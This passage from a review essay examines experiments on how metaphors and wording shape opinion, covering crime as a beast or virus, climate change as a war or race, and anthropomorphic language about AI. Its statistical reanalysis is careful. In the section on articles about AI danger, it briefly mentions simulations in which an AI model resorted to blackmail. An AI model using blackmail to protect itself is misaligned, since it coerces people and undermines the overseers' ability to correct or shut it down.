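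In the first two of the four experiments, participants ranked the five policies both before and after reading. The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants and was set in Almere, a real city, because the Netherlands is too small for an invented city with so much crime to be plausible. The second had 259 American participants and returned to Addison. Ranking the policies beforehand might have influenced the later answers, so the third experiment, with 252 Americans, left that step out. The researchers calculated that each of these three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. In the fourth, they analysed answers from 1,026 Americans.

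None of the four experiments found an effect of metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases. Among readers of the original report in the largest experiment, 52% of the beast group, 58% of the virus group and 56% of the "problem" group put an enforcement policy first. If anything, the difference between the beast and virus groups was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

Reading about crime did change people's answers, whichever version they read. The share who put enforcement first rose from 58% to 80% in the Dutch experiment and from 34% to 58% in the American one. People may reasonably change their minds when they learn that crime is rising by 10,000 incidents a year.

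This result calls for some caution because participants answered different questions before and after reading. They first ranked policies for the ten largest cities in their country, then for one city in the middle of a crime wave. Nobody ranked the policies twice without reading a report in between. Steen and colleagues also followed the 2013 scoring, so a participant who switched from job creation to neighbourhood watch counted as having moved towards enforcement.

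The null result for metaphors is also less decisive than it would be if all 1,026 participants had been in the comparison. They were split among six versions, and only 350 read the original report with "beast" or "virus" in it. A group of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (*w*) of 0.15, but only about a 40% chance if the true value is 0.09.

### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

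In their 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky criticised the study's statistics as well as its sample size. Steen and colleagues had combined each person's two highest-ranked policies into a score of 0, 1 or 2 and analysed it with a method meant for continuous measurements. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the null result, because Steen and colleagues also analysed first choices separately with a suitable method and again found no effect.

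Thibodeau and Boroditsky also rejected the "problem" version as a comparison condition because they did not consider it neutral. In 2011, however, they had used a report without a metaphor for much the same purpose. Once the vague answers were reclassified, about half of that report's readers had favoured enforcement. They took this as a sign of what people prefer without a metaphor, and as evidence that both "beast" and "virus" had an effect. If a text without a metaphor can't serve as a baseline, the result is not evidence that both metaphors had an effect.

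Their main argument concerned neighbourhood watch, whose rating shifted from 58.7 to 36.7 on the scale from reform to enforcement. By 2014 people also matched it with "virus" more often than with "beast". The researchers suggest that news about race and policing in 2013 and 2014 may have changed how Americans thought about such programmes.

To see what difference this made, they pooled the 350 people from the study by Steen and colleagues with 526 from a new experiment of their own, which used the same report and options. The table uses the pooled counts to show which policy people ranked first.

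| First choice | Beast (423 people) | Virus (453 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Street patrols | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Prison sentences | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Neighbourhood watch | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| Education | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Welfare and jobs | 23.9% | 17.9% |

The two groups clearly answered differently, even without coding the policies as enforcement or reform (*w* = 0.14). But after correcting for testing five policies, only the difference for neighbourhood watch is significant. If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, 54% of the beast group and 61% of the virus group chose enforcement, the opposite of the prediction. If it counts as reform, the shares choosing enforcement are 34.0% and 29.6%, as predicted.

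One good reason for the new coding is that its ratings date from the same months as the answers. Another is that the old classification was shaky from the start, since it rested on 35 people whose average rating was barely above the midpoint. Thibodeau and Boroditsky noted this in 2013, before anyone disputed their findings.

The case against it is that the researchers had already seen the data. They say they found the pattern when they reanalysed the answers that Steen and colleagues had published, then followed it up with their own studies. The policy is also easy to classify either way, because it combines residents watching for criminals, which sounds like enforcement, with community outreach, which sounds like reform.

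Even with the new coding, the evidence is weak. If the metaphor made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 34.0% and 29.6% would turn up about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky got a statistically significant result from a regression that also adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and politics. They used an algorithm to choose which characteristics to include based on how well the model fitted the data, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

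The chosen model allows the metaphor to affect men and women differently. The effect on women is significant, while the estimated effect on men is almost exactly zero. Nobody had predicted this difference, and in 2011 the same researchers had reported that the metaphors influenced men and women equally.

Another way to handle an ambiguous option is to exclude everyone who chose it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky did this in 2013, and their result held. When the same is done with the counts in the table, 43% of the remaining people in each group chose enforcement. This isn't a clean test, because the metaphor may have affected who chose neighbourhood watch and therefore who remains. Still, the pooled data don't support the theory once the disputed option is excluded.

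### Patrols or education

To avoid the problem with neighbourhood watch, Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated the experiment without it, using 521 new participants. The only options were street patrols and education reform, which people in both 2011 and 2014 had rated as clearly enforcement and clearly reform, respectively. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group.

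This is the best evidence for the effect in the dispute, because nobody can dispute how the answers were classified. It is also evidence, though not very strong, against the charge that the theory is supported only when answers are recoded. The researchers report an effect size (*w*) of 0.09, and reliably detecting an effect that small takes nearly 1,000 people.

Their significance test also makes the result look slightly stronger than it is. They tested whether the share of answers that fitted the metaphor, reported as 54.4%, was above 50%. Patrols were the more popular policy overall and count as a fit only for beast readers, so the share rises if more people happen to read about a beast, whether or not the metaphor has any effect. The published percentages suggest that this happened. A direct comparison of 61.0% with 53.4% does not quite reach significance. The gap is 7.6 points with a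 margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 16 points.

This result would reassure someone who already believed in the effect, but given the four null results, it could plausibly be due to chance. A preregistered replication with a few thousand participants and the same two policies would probably settle whether the effect is real.

### A German replication

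Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, replicated the first experiment from 2011, keeping its open question and repeated metaphors. They translated the report into German and gave it to students and graduates. Half the participants read that crime *is* a beast or a virus, and half read that it is *like* one. Whether the report used a metaphor or a simile made no overall difference.

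Of the 115 usable answers, 30 mixed enforcement and reform equally. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted such answers as half a point for each side. Christmann and Göhring dropped them because there were so many that splitting them would have blurred the comparison. Among the remaining 85 answers, 43% in the beast group and 24% in the virus group favored enforcement.

They call this a successful replication, but that depends on using a one-tailed test and leaving out the mixed answers. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. Their p-value was 0.034, and the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. A one-tailed test is defensible in a replication, where the expected direction is known. But when they kept the mixed answers and followed the original procedure,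 the difference was not significant even with a one-tailed test.

The sample was also too small. Christmann and Göhring planned for an effect size (*w*) of 0.3, about twice what earlier experiments had found. If there is no real effect, the risk of a false positive is 5% at any sample size, contrary to their concern that very large samples make coincidental differences significant.

They also doubted whether "beast" works as a metaphor for crime in German. The word is rare, and Germans mostly apply it to people. In a later survey, 30 students found "virus" the more common and more fitting metaphor. Researchers who translate AI metaphors face the same problem, since a word that suggests an obedient butler in one language may suggest a slave in another.

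Databases of replications can omit these complications. In an online atlas of replications, FORRT's entry for *Metaphors We Think With* (2011) lists the German study as the paper's only replication and records it as successful, based on the abstract.

### How large the effect could be

The estimates have shrunk over time. The gap between beast and virus readers was 17 or 18 points in 2011, 11 points in 2013 and between 4 and 8 points in the 2015 paper. The move from open questions to lists doesn't fully explain the decline, because one of the 2011 experiments also used a list. Participants chose from four topics to investigate further, and 40% of the beast group chose policing or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. That experiment had only 178 participants, so the gap may be exaggerated.

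Thibodeau and Boroditsky's most striking claim from 2011, that the metaphors divided people more than party politics did, has not held up either. They reported gaps of 18 to 22 points between the metaphors and 8 or 9 between Republicans and everyone else. In their 2013 data, Republicans were over 20 points more likely than Democrats or Independents to choose enforcement, about twice the gap between the metaphors. By 2015 they put the effect of the metaphor at 5 to 7 points and that of party at 10 to 20.

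They argue that one word is a minimal test, and that speakers who repeat and develop a metaphor may change more minds. This is plausible, but the direct evidence doesn't clearly support it. *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) reports two experiments, one for each metaphor, with 354 and 361 participants. Participants read one of five versions of a text about crime, which differed in how many sentences continued the metaphor, and rated how effective various policies would be. In one experiment, the ratings leaned towards policies that fitted the metaphor after an adjustment for political affiliation, while in the other they leaned towards policies that didn't fit. With about 70 people per version, neither experiment could have reliably detected a small effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

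The disagreement has since moved from whether metaphors influence reasoning to when they do. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), including Thibodeau, call framing powerful but add that "its effects are not inevitable". They may depend partly on prior knowledge. Steen and colleagues suggested that people may not need a metaphor to understand crime, and Christmann and Göhring mention another study of theirs in which metaphors for current German political issues swayed only people who knew little about those issues. If so, metaphors might matter more for AI, which few people understand, than for crime, but this needs to be tested in experiments on AI.

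The crime experiments measured only choices between policies, which are narrower than judgments of control, rights and risk. Participants chose straight after reading a short text full of phrases that fitted both metaphors, and nobody checked whether their preferences lasted until the next day. At most, the results suggest that a single well-placed word about AI may move perhaps 5 to 8 people in 100 from one listed policy to another.

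## Climate change as a war or a race

The crime experiments measured which policies people chose. Experiments on climate change come closer to measuring judgments of risk, because researchers ask participants how urgent and worrying they find the problem. These experiments mostly test the metaphor of war, which politicians and journalists also apply to drugs, poverty and cancer. An alternative metaphor is a race. Both imply effort, but a race has a finishing line and, unlike a war, no enemy and usually no casualties.

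Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, compared the war and race metaphors. In their study, 3,000 Americans read a short fictional news article online about American efforts to cut emissions, according to an article in The Conversation. Depending on the version, the fictional article included the question of when Americans would start to "combat" excessive energy use (war), "go after" it (race) or "address" it (neutral). The researchers also varied the deadline. Half the articles gave 2025 as the target date for cutting emissions by more than 25% and warned of what would happen if emissions did not fall within 10 years. The other half gave 2115 and 100 years.

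People who read about climate change as a war saw it as more urgent and risky than people who read about it as a race, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. This held for both deadlines. Answers from people who read the neutral text tended to fall in between.

The war metaphor made people feel more urgency than the race metaphor did. A researcher could reasonably have predicted the opposite, since a race is a contest of speed. *When do Metaphorical Frames Exhibit Psycholinguistic Effects?* (Stanojević, Tonković and Peti-Stantić, 2023) suggests that the race metaphor highlights the need to act quickly but hides the danger. That is plausible, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain.

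The effect was small, according to Hinić (2023), who later tested the war metaphor in Croatia for a master's thesis, *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena*. For ratings like these, the usual effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the 3,000 participants were divided evenly among the three wordings, a *d* of only about 0.09 would have been statistically significant. The finding therefore shows that the wording made some difference, but that difference could have been very small.

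### A neutral text in the middle

The neutral text scored between the other two, so the separate effect of each metaphor is hard to determine. Suppose people rate urgency from 1 to 5 and the averages are 4.10 for war, 4.05 for neutral and 4.00 for race. The war metaphor may have raised urgency a little and the race metaphor lowered it a little, or only one of them may have had an effect, with chance moving the neutral average away from the other metaphor's average. The gap between war and race is the same in both cases.

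If the war metaphor accounts for the whole difference between the two framings, campaigners should use it. But if the difference arises only because the race metaphor makes climate change sound like a sport, they just need to avoid that metaphor, and plain language would work as well as talk of war. Flusberg and colleagues write in their 2024 review of framing research that war metaphors heighten the sense of urgency around an issue. The comparison with the race metaphor doesn't establish this, because the race metaphor alone could produce the same difference.

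Telling the explanations apart takes a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two averages, a study needs about 15.7/*d*² people per group. If *d* is 0.12 between war and race, the study needs about 1,100 people per group. If the neutral text lies halfway between them, each metaphor differs from it by 0.06, and the study needs almost 4,400 per group.

The war and neutral texts, both reprinted in *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025), also differ in ways that have little to do with metaphor. The war text refers to the "destruction" of natural resources, which is worse than the "use" mentioned in the neutral text, with or without a war metaphor. The neutral text isn't especially calm either, as it ends by calling climate change "a situation we can't afford to ignore!"

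### Alarm and support for action

Someone can find a problem more frightening without wanting to do more about it. Gaele and colleagues measured fear and the desire to act separately and compared the results by party. They recruited liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans through Prolific and analysed answers from 63 of each. About half of each group read an article that used a war metaphor, and the rest read a neutral one. To keep Republicans from assuming that a liberal had written the article, a note described its author as a science journalist who had never voted.

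Participants answered questions about fear, anger and climate policy before and after reading. The fear questionnaire was scored from 8 to 48 points. The questionnaire on support for climate action, which covered government policies and personal efforts, was scored from 7 to 42.

| Average score | War text, before | War text, after | Neutral text, before | Neutral text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
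| Fear | 11.70 | 13.60 | 11.98 | 12.76 |
| Support for action | 28.86 | 29.64 | 29.38 | 29.21 |

Fear rose significantly among people who read the war text but not among those who read the neutral one. Within the war group, the rise was significant for Republicans but not for Democrats. Support rose significantly among Democrats who read the war text and hardly changed among Republicans who read it. Gaele and colleagues conclude that the war metaphor persuades mainly Democrats but alarms Republicans, whose inaction therefore can't be due to indifference.

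The evidence on fear is weaker than this summary suggests. A significant change in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ significantly. After reading, the two groups' fear scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.41). Fear rose by 1.1 points more in the war group, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

Fear rose by about 0.43 standard deviations of the individual changes among Republicans who read the war text, 0.31 among Republicans who read the neutral text and 0.20 among Democrats who read the war text. With only 31 or 32 people in each of these groups, chance could easily produce such differences. The questionnaire measured general anxiety, with statements such as "I feel anxious", so it doesn't show whether people became more afraid of climate change in particular.

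The evidence for the party difference in support is stronger because the researchers tested it directly. The war text raised Democrats' support by about 2 points more than Republicans', a statistically significant difference. For both parties together, the war text raised support by 0.95 points more than the neutral text (*d* of about 0.09), significant only at the lenient 10% level. By comparison, Democrats started out 10 to 15 points above Republicans with otherwise similar characteristics.

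Even these effects may not come from the metaphor. Gaele and colleagues added exclamation marks and the sentence "We must keep the enemy away from us!" to make the war version more frightening, and cut the word "excessive" and the target date to make the neutral version flatter. A reader who became more worried may have been responding to the punctuation or the deadline.

Still, the study is a good reason to measure fear and support separately, since changes in fear did not predict changes in support. One likely explanation is that 43% of the Republicans did not believe that climate change was real and mainly caused by humans. They had little reason to back limits on emissions, however unsettling the article. Similarly, someone who hears AI called a hostile god may become more afraid of it and still oppose regulation, for instance because they don't trust the government to regulate it well.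 A study that measured only fear would then be misleading about how the metaphor affects judgments about control.

Other studies differ on whether liberals or conservatives are easier to sway. Gaele and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment with several other climate metaphors, including corporations as drug addicts. Liberals and conservatives both liked the articles, but only liberals became more supportive of action. The metaphors in the 2013 crime experiments also had less effect on Republicans. But Hinić cites an Italian-led study of war metaphors for COVID-19 that found no overall effect and more influence on right-leaning participants than on others.

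### Climate studies that found no effect

Hinić's own experiment closely followed the one from 2017, but in Croatian and without the race metaphor. In May 2022, 310 people read that the country faced either a war against climate change or a "problem", with a deadline 10 or 100 years away. Neither the metaphor nor the deadline significantly affected how urgent, worrying or solvable people found the problem, or how willing they were to change their behaviour. On average, people rated its urgency at about 4.2 out of 5 both with and without the war metaphor.

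This sample was too small to detect the original effect. With 179 people in the war groups and 131 in the others, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true *d* of about 0.32 and about a one in seven chance of detecting one of 0.1. Leaving out the race metaphor made an effect even harder to detect, because in 2017 the war text differed less from the neutral text than from the race text. Hinić also notes that the earlier study had many more participants and could detect smaller effects.

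The participants may also have been particularly hard to influence. Hinić recruited them through Facebook groups and acquaintances, and most were well educated and left-leaning. Their belief in climate change averaged 4.78 out of 5, so there was little room for the metaphor to raise their concern. The war in Ukraine had also begun three months earlier. Hinić suggests that people exposed to a real war can feel hopeless when they come across the word "war", so the metaphor may have had different associations than in 2017.

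Stanojević and colleagues tested a subtler pair of metaphors on about 460 Americans. One text described people moving through time towards a disaster ("we're heading towards disaster"), and the other described the disaster moving towards them. An earlier experiment by Flusberg's group had found that climate change seemed more urgent when the disaster moved, but that experiment also varied the speed and timing of the change. Stanojević and colleagues varied only the metaphor and found no significant difference in urgency, concern, willingness to act or distress.

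Their study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.26, but only about a 20% chance if the true effect was 0.1. Average urgency was 4.46 when the disaster approached people and 4.35 when people approached the disaster, a difference of about *d* = 0.11 in the predicted direction. The result is therefore compatible with no effect or with a small one of the kind the earlier research would suggest. It is also weak evidence about war and race metaphors, because the two texts use nearly the same words in a different order and neither introduces a vivid new subject.

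Stanojević and colleagues also suggest that they found no effect because Americans had become harder to alarm. Their participants' average belief in climate change was 4.42 out of 5, compared with just under 4 in the 2016 data behind the war and race study, and only 14% of their participants were Republicans. In the 2017 study, urgency and perceived risk differed between three rounds of data collection, which the researchers attributed to hot weather and the elections. Political orientation was strongly related to urgency in Stanojević and colleagues' data (*r* = −0.58), so who takes part, and when, probably matters far more than which metaphor they read.

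### Metaphor and persuasion across studies

Single experiments of this size can't settle whether metaphors persuade, but a meta-analysis can combine many of them into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) combined research published between 1983 and 2000 and found that metaphors changed attitudes slightly more than literal language did, with an average effect of *r* = 0.07 (a *d* of about 0.14).

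The effect rose to *r* = 0.42, or a *d* of about 0.93, when a message about a familiar subject used a single, novel metaphor early and did not extend it. Sopory and Dillard call these conditions optimal. The figure probably overstates what a well-chosen metaphor can do, because they examined seven features that might strengthen or weaken the effect, and the best combination in a set of past studies usually looks strong partly by chance.

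The individual conditions are still informative. The advantage of an early metaphor fits the finding that "beast" and "virus" had no effect when they appeared at the end of a crime report. The advantage of a single metaphor counts against the suggestion that speakers could change more minds by developing one at length.

Their finding on familiar subjects also makes it less likely that metaphors are especially powerful for a subject as poorly understood as AI. People who know almost nothing about a subject may not be able to work out what the metaphor implies about it. Thibodeau and others, cited by Hinić, reconcile the two views by proposing that metaphors most influence people who know a moderate amount, because those who know more have already made up their minds. If they are right, metaphors for AI may affect casual users of chatbots more than they affect engineers or people who have never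 tried one.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a larger and more recent analysis. It covers 91 studies on political subjects from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, and each study compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. If half the readers of a literal text supported a policy, an effect of this size would raise support to about 54% among readers of a metaphorical version.

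Brugman and colleagues divided the studies into two kinds. In 55 of them, researchers changed individual words, for example by describing the euro crisis with phrases such as "under fire" and "losing ground". In the other 36, the metaphor was in the overall approach. For instance, news coverage that treats an election as a game concentrates on who is ahead in the polls, even if it contains no sporting vocabulary. The table gives the average *d* for each kind, with the number of studies in brackets.

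| Outcome | Metaphorical words | Metaphorical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.04 (55) | 0.22 (36) |
| Beliefs | 0.27 (16) | 0.33 (7) |
| Attitudes | 0.03 (44) | 0.20 (35) |
| Intentions | not significant (5) | not significant (5) |

Metaphorical concepts had more than five times the effect of single metaphorical words. Brugman and colleagues think this is because a concept shapes how readers understand the whole subject. Another explanation is that the studies of concepts changed the content of the articles along with the metaphor. An article about who is winning an election gives readers different facts from an article about the candidates' policies. It may make them more cynical about politics because it leaves out the policies, not because it uses a metaphor. The studies of single words are a cleaner test of metaphor, and the effect in those was close to zero.

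The results by outcome fit the distinction between alarm and support. Changing words had a noticeable effect on beliefs, which included judgments of how threatening something is, and almost none on attitudes, which included policy preferences. The estimate for beliefs is imprecise, though, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.48. None of the 91 studies measured what people did in politics.

Publication bias, journals' preference for significant results, may have inflated even these modest averages, because small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Two statistical tests found larger effects in smaller studies, a pattern consistent with this bias. The average *d* was 0.13 for studies in journals and 0.05 for dissertations and other outlets, a difference just short of significance. Another method estimated that only one study was missing and left the average at 0.11. Brugman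 and colleagues also looked for signs that researchers had reanalysed their data until they got a significant result, and found none. They conclude that the true effect could be somewhat smaller than their estimate.

Results also varied a lot around the average. About 69% of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so some metaphors probably work better than others. This may depend partly on the subject. Stanojević and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by van Stee in which metaphors had a significant effect in studies of advertising and crime, but not of other topics.

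An AI experiment that changes a single word and asks about policy will therefore probably find a very small effect. If *d* is 0.04, comparing one metaphor with a neutral text would require almost 20,000 participants. These averages compare metaphors with literal language, so the gap between two metaphors could be larger. If "servant" lowered support for a restriction by 0.04 and "god" raised it by the same amount, the gap would be 0.08, and about 5,000 participants could detect it.

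## AI described as an agent or as a machine

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Hou, Hao and colleagues, is the most direct test of wording about AI. It had only 815 participants, but it varied the wording throughout the text instead of changing a single word. The participants, Americans with no background in computer science, each read seven or eight pages of articles. Two groups read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each technology, one group's articles used anthropomorphic language and the other's avoided it. A fifth group read about the dangers of AI.

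To make the plain version of the articles, the researchers replaced verbs associated with people, so "the model thinks about the problem" became "the model processes the problem". They also changed who was acting, so an AI that "is crafting content" became one that people use to produce content. The plain version therefore comes close to the tool metaphor. The anthropomorphic version presents AI as an agent that acts on its own, but doesn't indicate whether it is obedient like a servant or powerful like a god.

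Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also rated how much they agreed with statements about losing control of AI, such as that humans may become unable to turn off advanced systems. Other questions covered whether AI will match or replace people, how much safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good for society.

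The table shows how much more people's answers changed after the anthropomorphic articles than after the plain ones, averaged over both technologies. The differences and margins of error are approximations calculated from the p-values and Bayes factors that Hou and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Difference | Margin of error | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility (rank, 1–3) | −0.01 | 0.07 | 6.7 |
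| Developer's responsibility (rank, 1–3) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 6.4 |
| AI's responsibility (rank, 1–3) | −0.01 | 0.07 | 7.3 |
| Humans may lose control (five-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 7.1 |
| Testing can make AI safe (five-point scale) | −0.03 | 0.11 | 8.0 |
| AI is good for society (five-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 8.2 |
| AI will be as good as doctors | 0 points | 5 points | 4.9 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | −1 point | 3 points | 6.2 |
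| AI will be as good as teachers | 4 points | 5 points | 1.8 |
| Would prefer AI to teachers | −1 point | 3 points | 5.9 |
| AI will replace human experts | 1 point | 4 points | 4.9 |
| AI can substitute for human interaction | 2 points | 5 points | 3.8 |
| Average of the six replacement questions | 1 point | 2 points | 9.2 |

None of the 13 differences is statistically significant. The largest, on teachers, comes almost entirely from the articles on language models, where people who read the anthropomorphic wording were about 7 points more likely to think AI would match human teachers (*p* = 0.052). With two technologies and 13 outcomes, we would expect about one result that strong by chance.

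### How small an effect the experiment rules out

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in the table means the answers were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of a size the researchers considered plausible. They count any factor above 3 as moderate evidence that the wording made no difference, and 12 of the 13 outcomes are above 3.

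This conclusion depends on which sizes they considered plausible. Suppose an estimate has a standard error *s* (the typical size of its chance error) and lies *z* standard errors from zero. The Bayes factor in favour of no difference is then

BF = √(1 + τ²/*s*²) × exp(−(*z*²/2) × τ²/(τ² + *s*²))

where τ is roughly the size of effect the researchers expect if wording matters. Hou and colleagues set τ at 0.5 points for the five-point scales. For loss of control, *s* is about 0.058 and *z* about 0.6, which gives a factor of about 7. If they had expected effects of around 0.1 points, the same answers would have given a factor of about 1.8, which is hardly evidence of anything.

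A τ of 0.5 seems too large, since even the articles on AI's dangers moved opinions by no more than 0.4 points. The researchers repeated their analysis with half that τ and describe the results as generally consistent, but their published figures differ substantially. Of the 26 results for the two technologies taken separately, 17 favoured no difference at a τ of 0.5, but only 5 did at 0.25. Neither result for loss of control was among those 5.

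The experiment therefore provides good evidence against a large immediate effect but little evidence about a small one. Outside the danger group it had 718 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.21. In the political studies that Brugman and colleagues combined, metaphorical words had an average *d* of 0.04. The experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size, so its result gives no reason to stop expecting one.

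### Why some participants read about danger

An experiment may find no effect because no text could have changed the answers to its questions, or because participants weren't paying attention. The danger articles help to rule out both explanations. They came from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and a report of simulations in which an AI model resorted to blackmail.

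People who read them became less positive about AI's effect on society (by 0.40 points) and less confident in safety testing (by 0.32 points). In the other four groups, both averages rose slightly. The questions were evidently sensitive enough to show a change after one sitting.

The danger articles also seem to have affected views about control, although Hou and colleagues call that result inconclusive. They tested only whether agreement with the statements about losing control changed within the danger group, where it fell by 0.14 points. But agreement fell in every group, probably because the statements shown after reading were different and easier to disagree with. It fell by 0.29 and 0.41 points in the two groups that read about language models, and by 0.75 and 0.69 in the two that read about recommendation systems. The danger group ended up about 0.2 points more worried than the language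 model groups and almost 0.6 more worried than the recommendation system groups. Both gaps are statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 0.18 each, estimated from the published figures.

The same comparison shows that the technology people read about mattered more than the wording. Agreement that humans may lose control fell about 0.37 points less among people who had read about language models than among those who had read about recommendation systems. That difference is roughly ten times the estimated effect of anthropomorphic wording. This is unsurprising, since few people worry about losing control of a system that suggests films.

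The danger articles didn't clearly change answers about responsibility or the replacement of workers either, so it's possible that no text of this length would have. They also differed from the other articles in facts, tone and vocabulary all at once, and contained anthropomorphic language of their own. Their effects therefore show that reading can change opinions about AI, but not which feature of the text caused the change.

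Hou and colleagues point out that anthropomorphic language might affect people gradually, over years of exposure, in which case one session would miss the effect. Also, 89% of their participants had used a chatbot, and many must have already read hundreds of sentences in which AI "thinks" or "knows". Reading a few more pages of such language may have added little, and reading a few pages without it may not have undone the habit of thinking of AI that way.

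### Blame for harmful advice

Grammar seems especially likely to affect judgments of responsibility. In a 2010 experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, participants read about a woman at a restaurant table who either "toppled the candle" or reached for a napkin as "the candle toppled". Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more for the damage.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) applied this idea to AI. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", which the company had designed to give advice based on the company's data. The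 students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. The researchers had 122 participants after excluding those who did not finish or could not recall the story.

| Average responsibility | Agent version (57 people) | Instrument version (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average ratings barely differ, but the researchers consider them uninformative because the ratings were unevenly spread, with many at exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used a regression suited to such data, included each student's self-rated experience with AI, and found that the agent version increased the blame on the AI among students with little experience but not among those with more (*p* = 0.032 for the difference).

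The paper gives a plausible reason for this. People who don't know how a system works may reason about it as if it were a person, and agentive wording encourages them to. People with more experience already have another way to think about it. The paper cites two robot studies that fit this explanation. Factory workers found a robot more humanlike when it was called Paul and described as something that "waits patiently" during their lunch break, while technology students did not.

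The paper also makes the doubtful claim that the agent version reduced blame on the company, which would matter for lawsuits if true. The company's average blame was nearly 3 points higher in the agent version, though with a margin of error of about 8 points. When a regression lets the effect of wording depend on experience, the "main effect" applies only to people at one level of experience, not to the average reader. The main effect here also has the same sign as the corresponding figure for blame on the AI. If the researchers coded the two versions the same way both times, inexperienced students blamed the company more in the agent version, and only experienced ones blamed it less.

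Another reason for caution is that the texts differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version says that anybody made an error, and the instrument version mentions the company more often. The researchers also did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. They argue that 122 were enough because the estimated effect had stopped changing much as they added people. But any running estimate changes less as the sample grows, because each new person counts for less, and it can settle on the wrong value.

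Hou and colleagues provide a partial check, since their edits also changed AI from an agent into an instrument and they excluded people with a background in computer science. If agentive wording mainly sways inexperienced people, they had a good chance of finding an effect, but they found none on how people ranked the AI, the developer and the user. However, their participants read about AI in general and then judged unrelated incidents, whereas the students judged the incident whose wording had varied. The two results can both be right if grammar affects blame for the event it describes but has little effect on other judgments.

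How much people blame an AI depends much more on what it does than on how it is described. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of the AI and the human in a story. When the AI had medium agency, the swap lowered average blame on it from 74 to 26. When its agency was low, the swap made no significant difference. A change in an AI's role is a good reason to judge it differently. Blame fell by 48 points here, compared with a gap of less than 1 point between the two descriptions of Dr. A.I.

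### Trust in imaginary products

Critics of anthropomorphic language often worry that it makes people trust AI too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain description of each. For each pair, participants read the anthropomorphic description of one product and the plain description of the other, then chose the product they would trust more. The researchers varied which product got which description, so that liking a particular product could not produce an overall preference for one kind of wording.

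When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%. The split was almost the same when they judged which product would work better for users in general. Neither difference was statistically significant. With nearly 5,000 choices, the margin of error for each share is about 1.4 percentage points, which rules out a strong overall preference.

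Inie and colleagues also divided anthropomorphic language into four kinds: words for thinking, words for acting independently, biological metaphors such as "neurons", and words for communicating. They ran the study twice, with a different kind of language for each product the second time, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the product. People favoured the anthropomorphic descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants by about 56% to 44% across both rounds. This preference persisted when the kind of language changed, which suggests that it depended more on what the product does than on which human quality the description gave it.

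This might be because people want a personal assistant to understand them but don't need that from a drone. That is a guess, though, and the researchers tested many combinations, not all of which gave consistent results. People preferred the plain descriptions of drones in the first round but not in the second.

The descriptions led some participants to think they were choosing between AI and something else. The plain description of one product replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and a participant who chose it wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal product because they believed it did not use neural networks. Part of any difference in trust may therefore come from attitudes to AI itself.

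The design also can't show whether wording raises or lowers trust in both products at once. Several participants said they distrusted both and had picked the less dangerous one, but they are counted the same as people who would happily use either.

### Metaphors for a chatbot that people then use

In all these experiments, participants had only a text to rely on. People who use an AI system after hearing it described can compare the description with their own experience, which may erase or reverse the description's effect.

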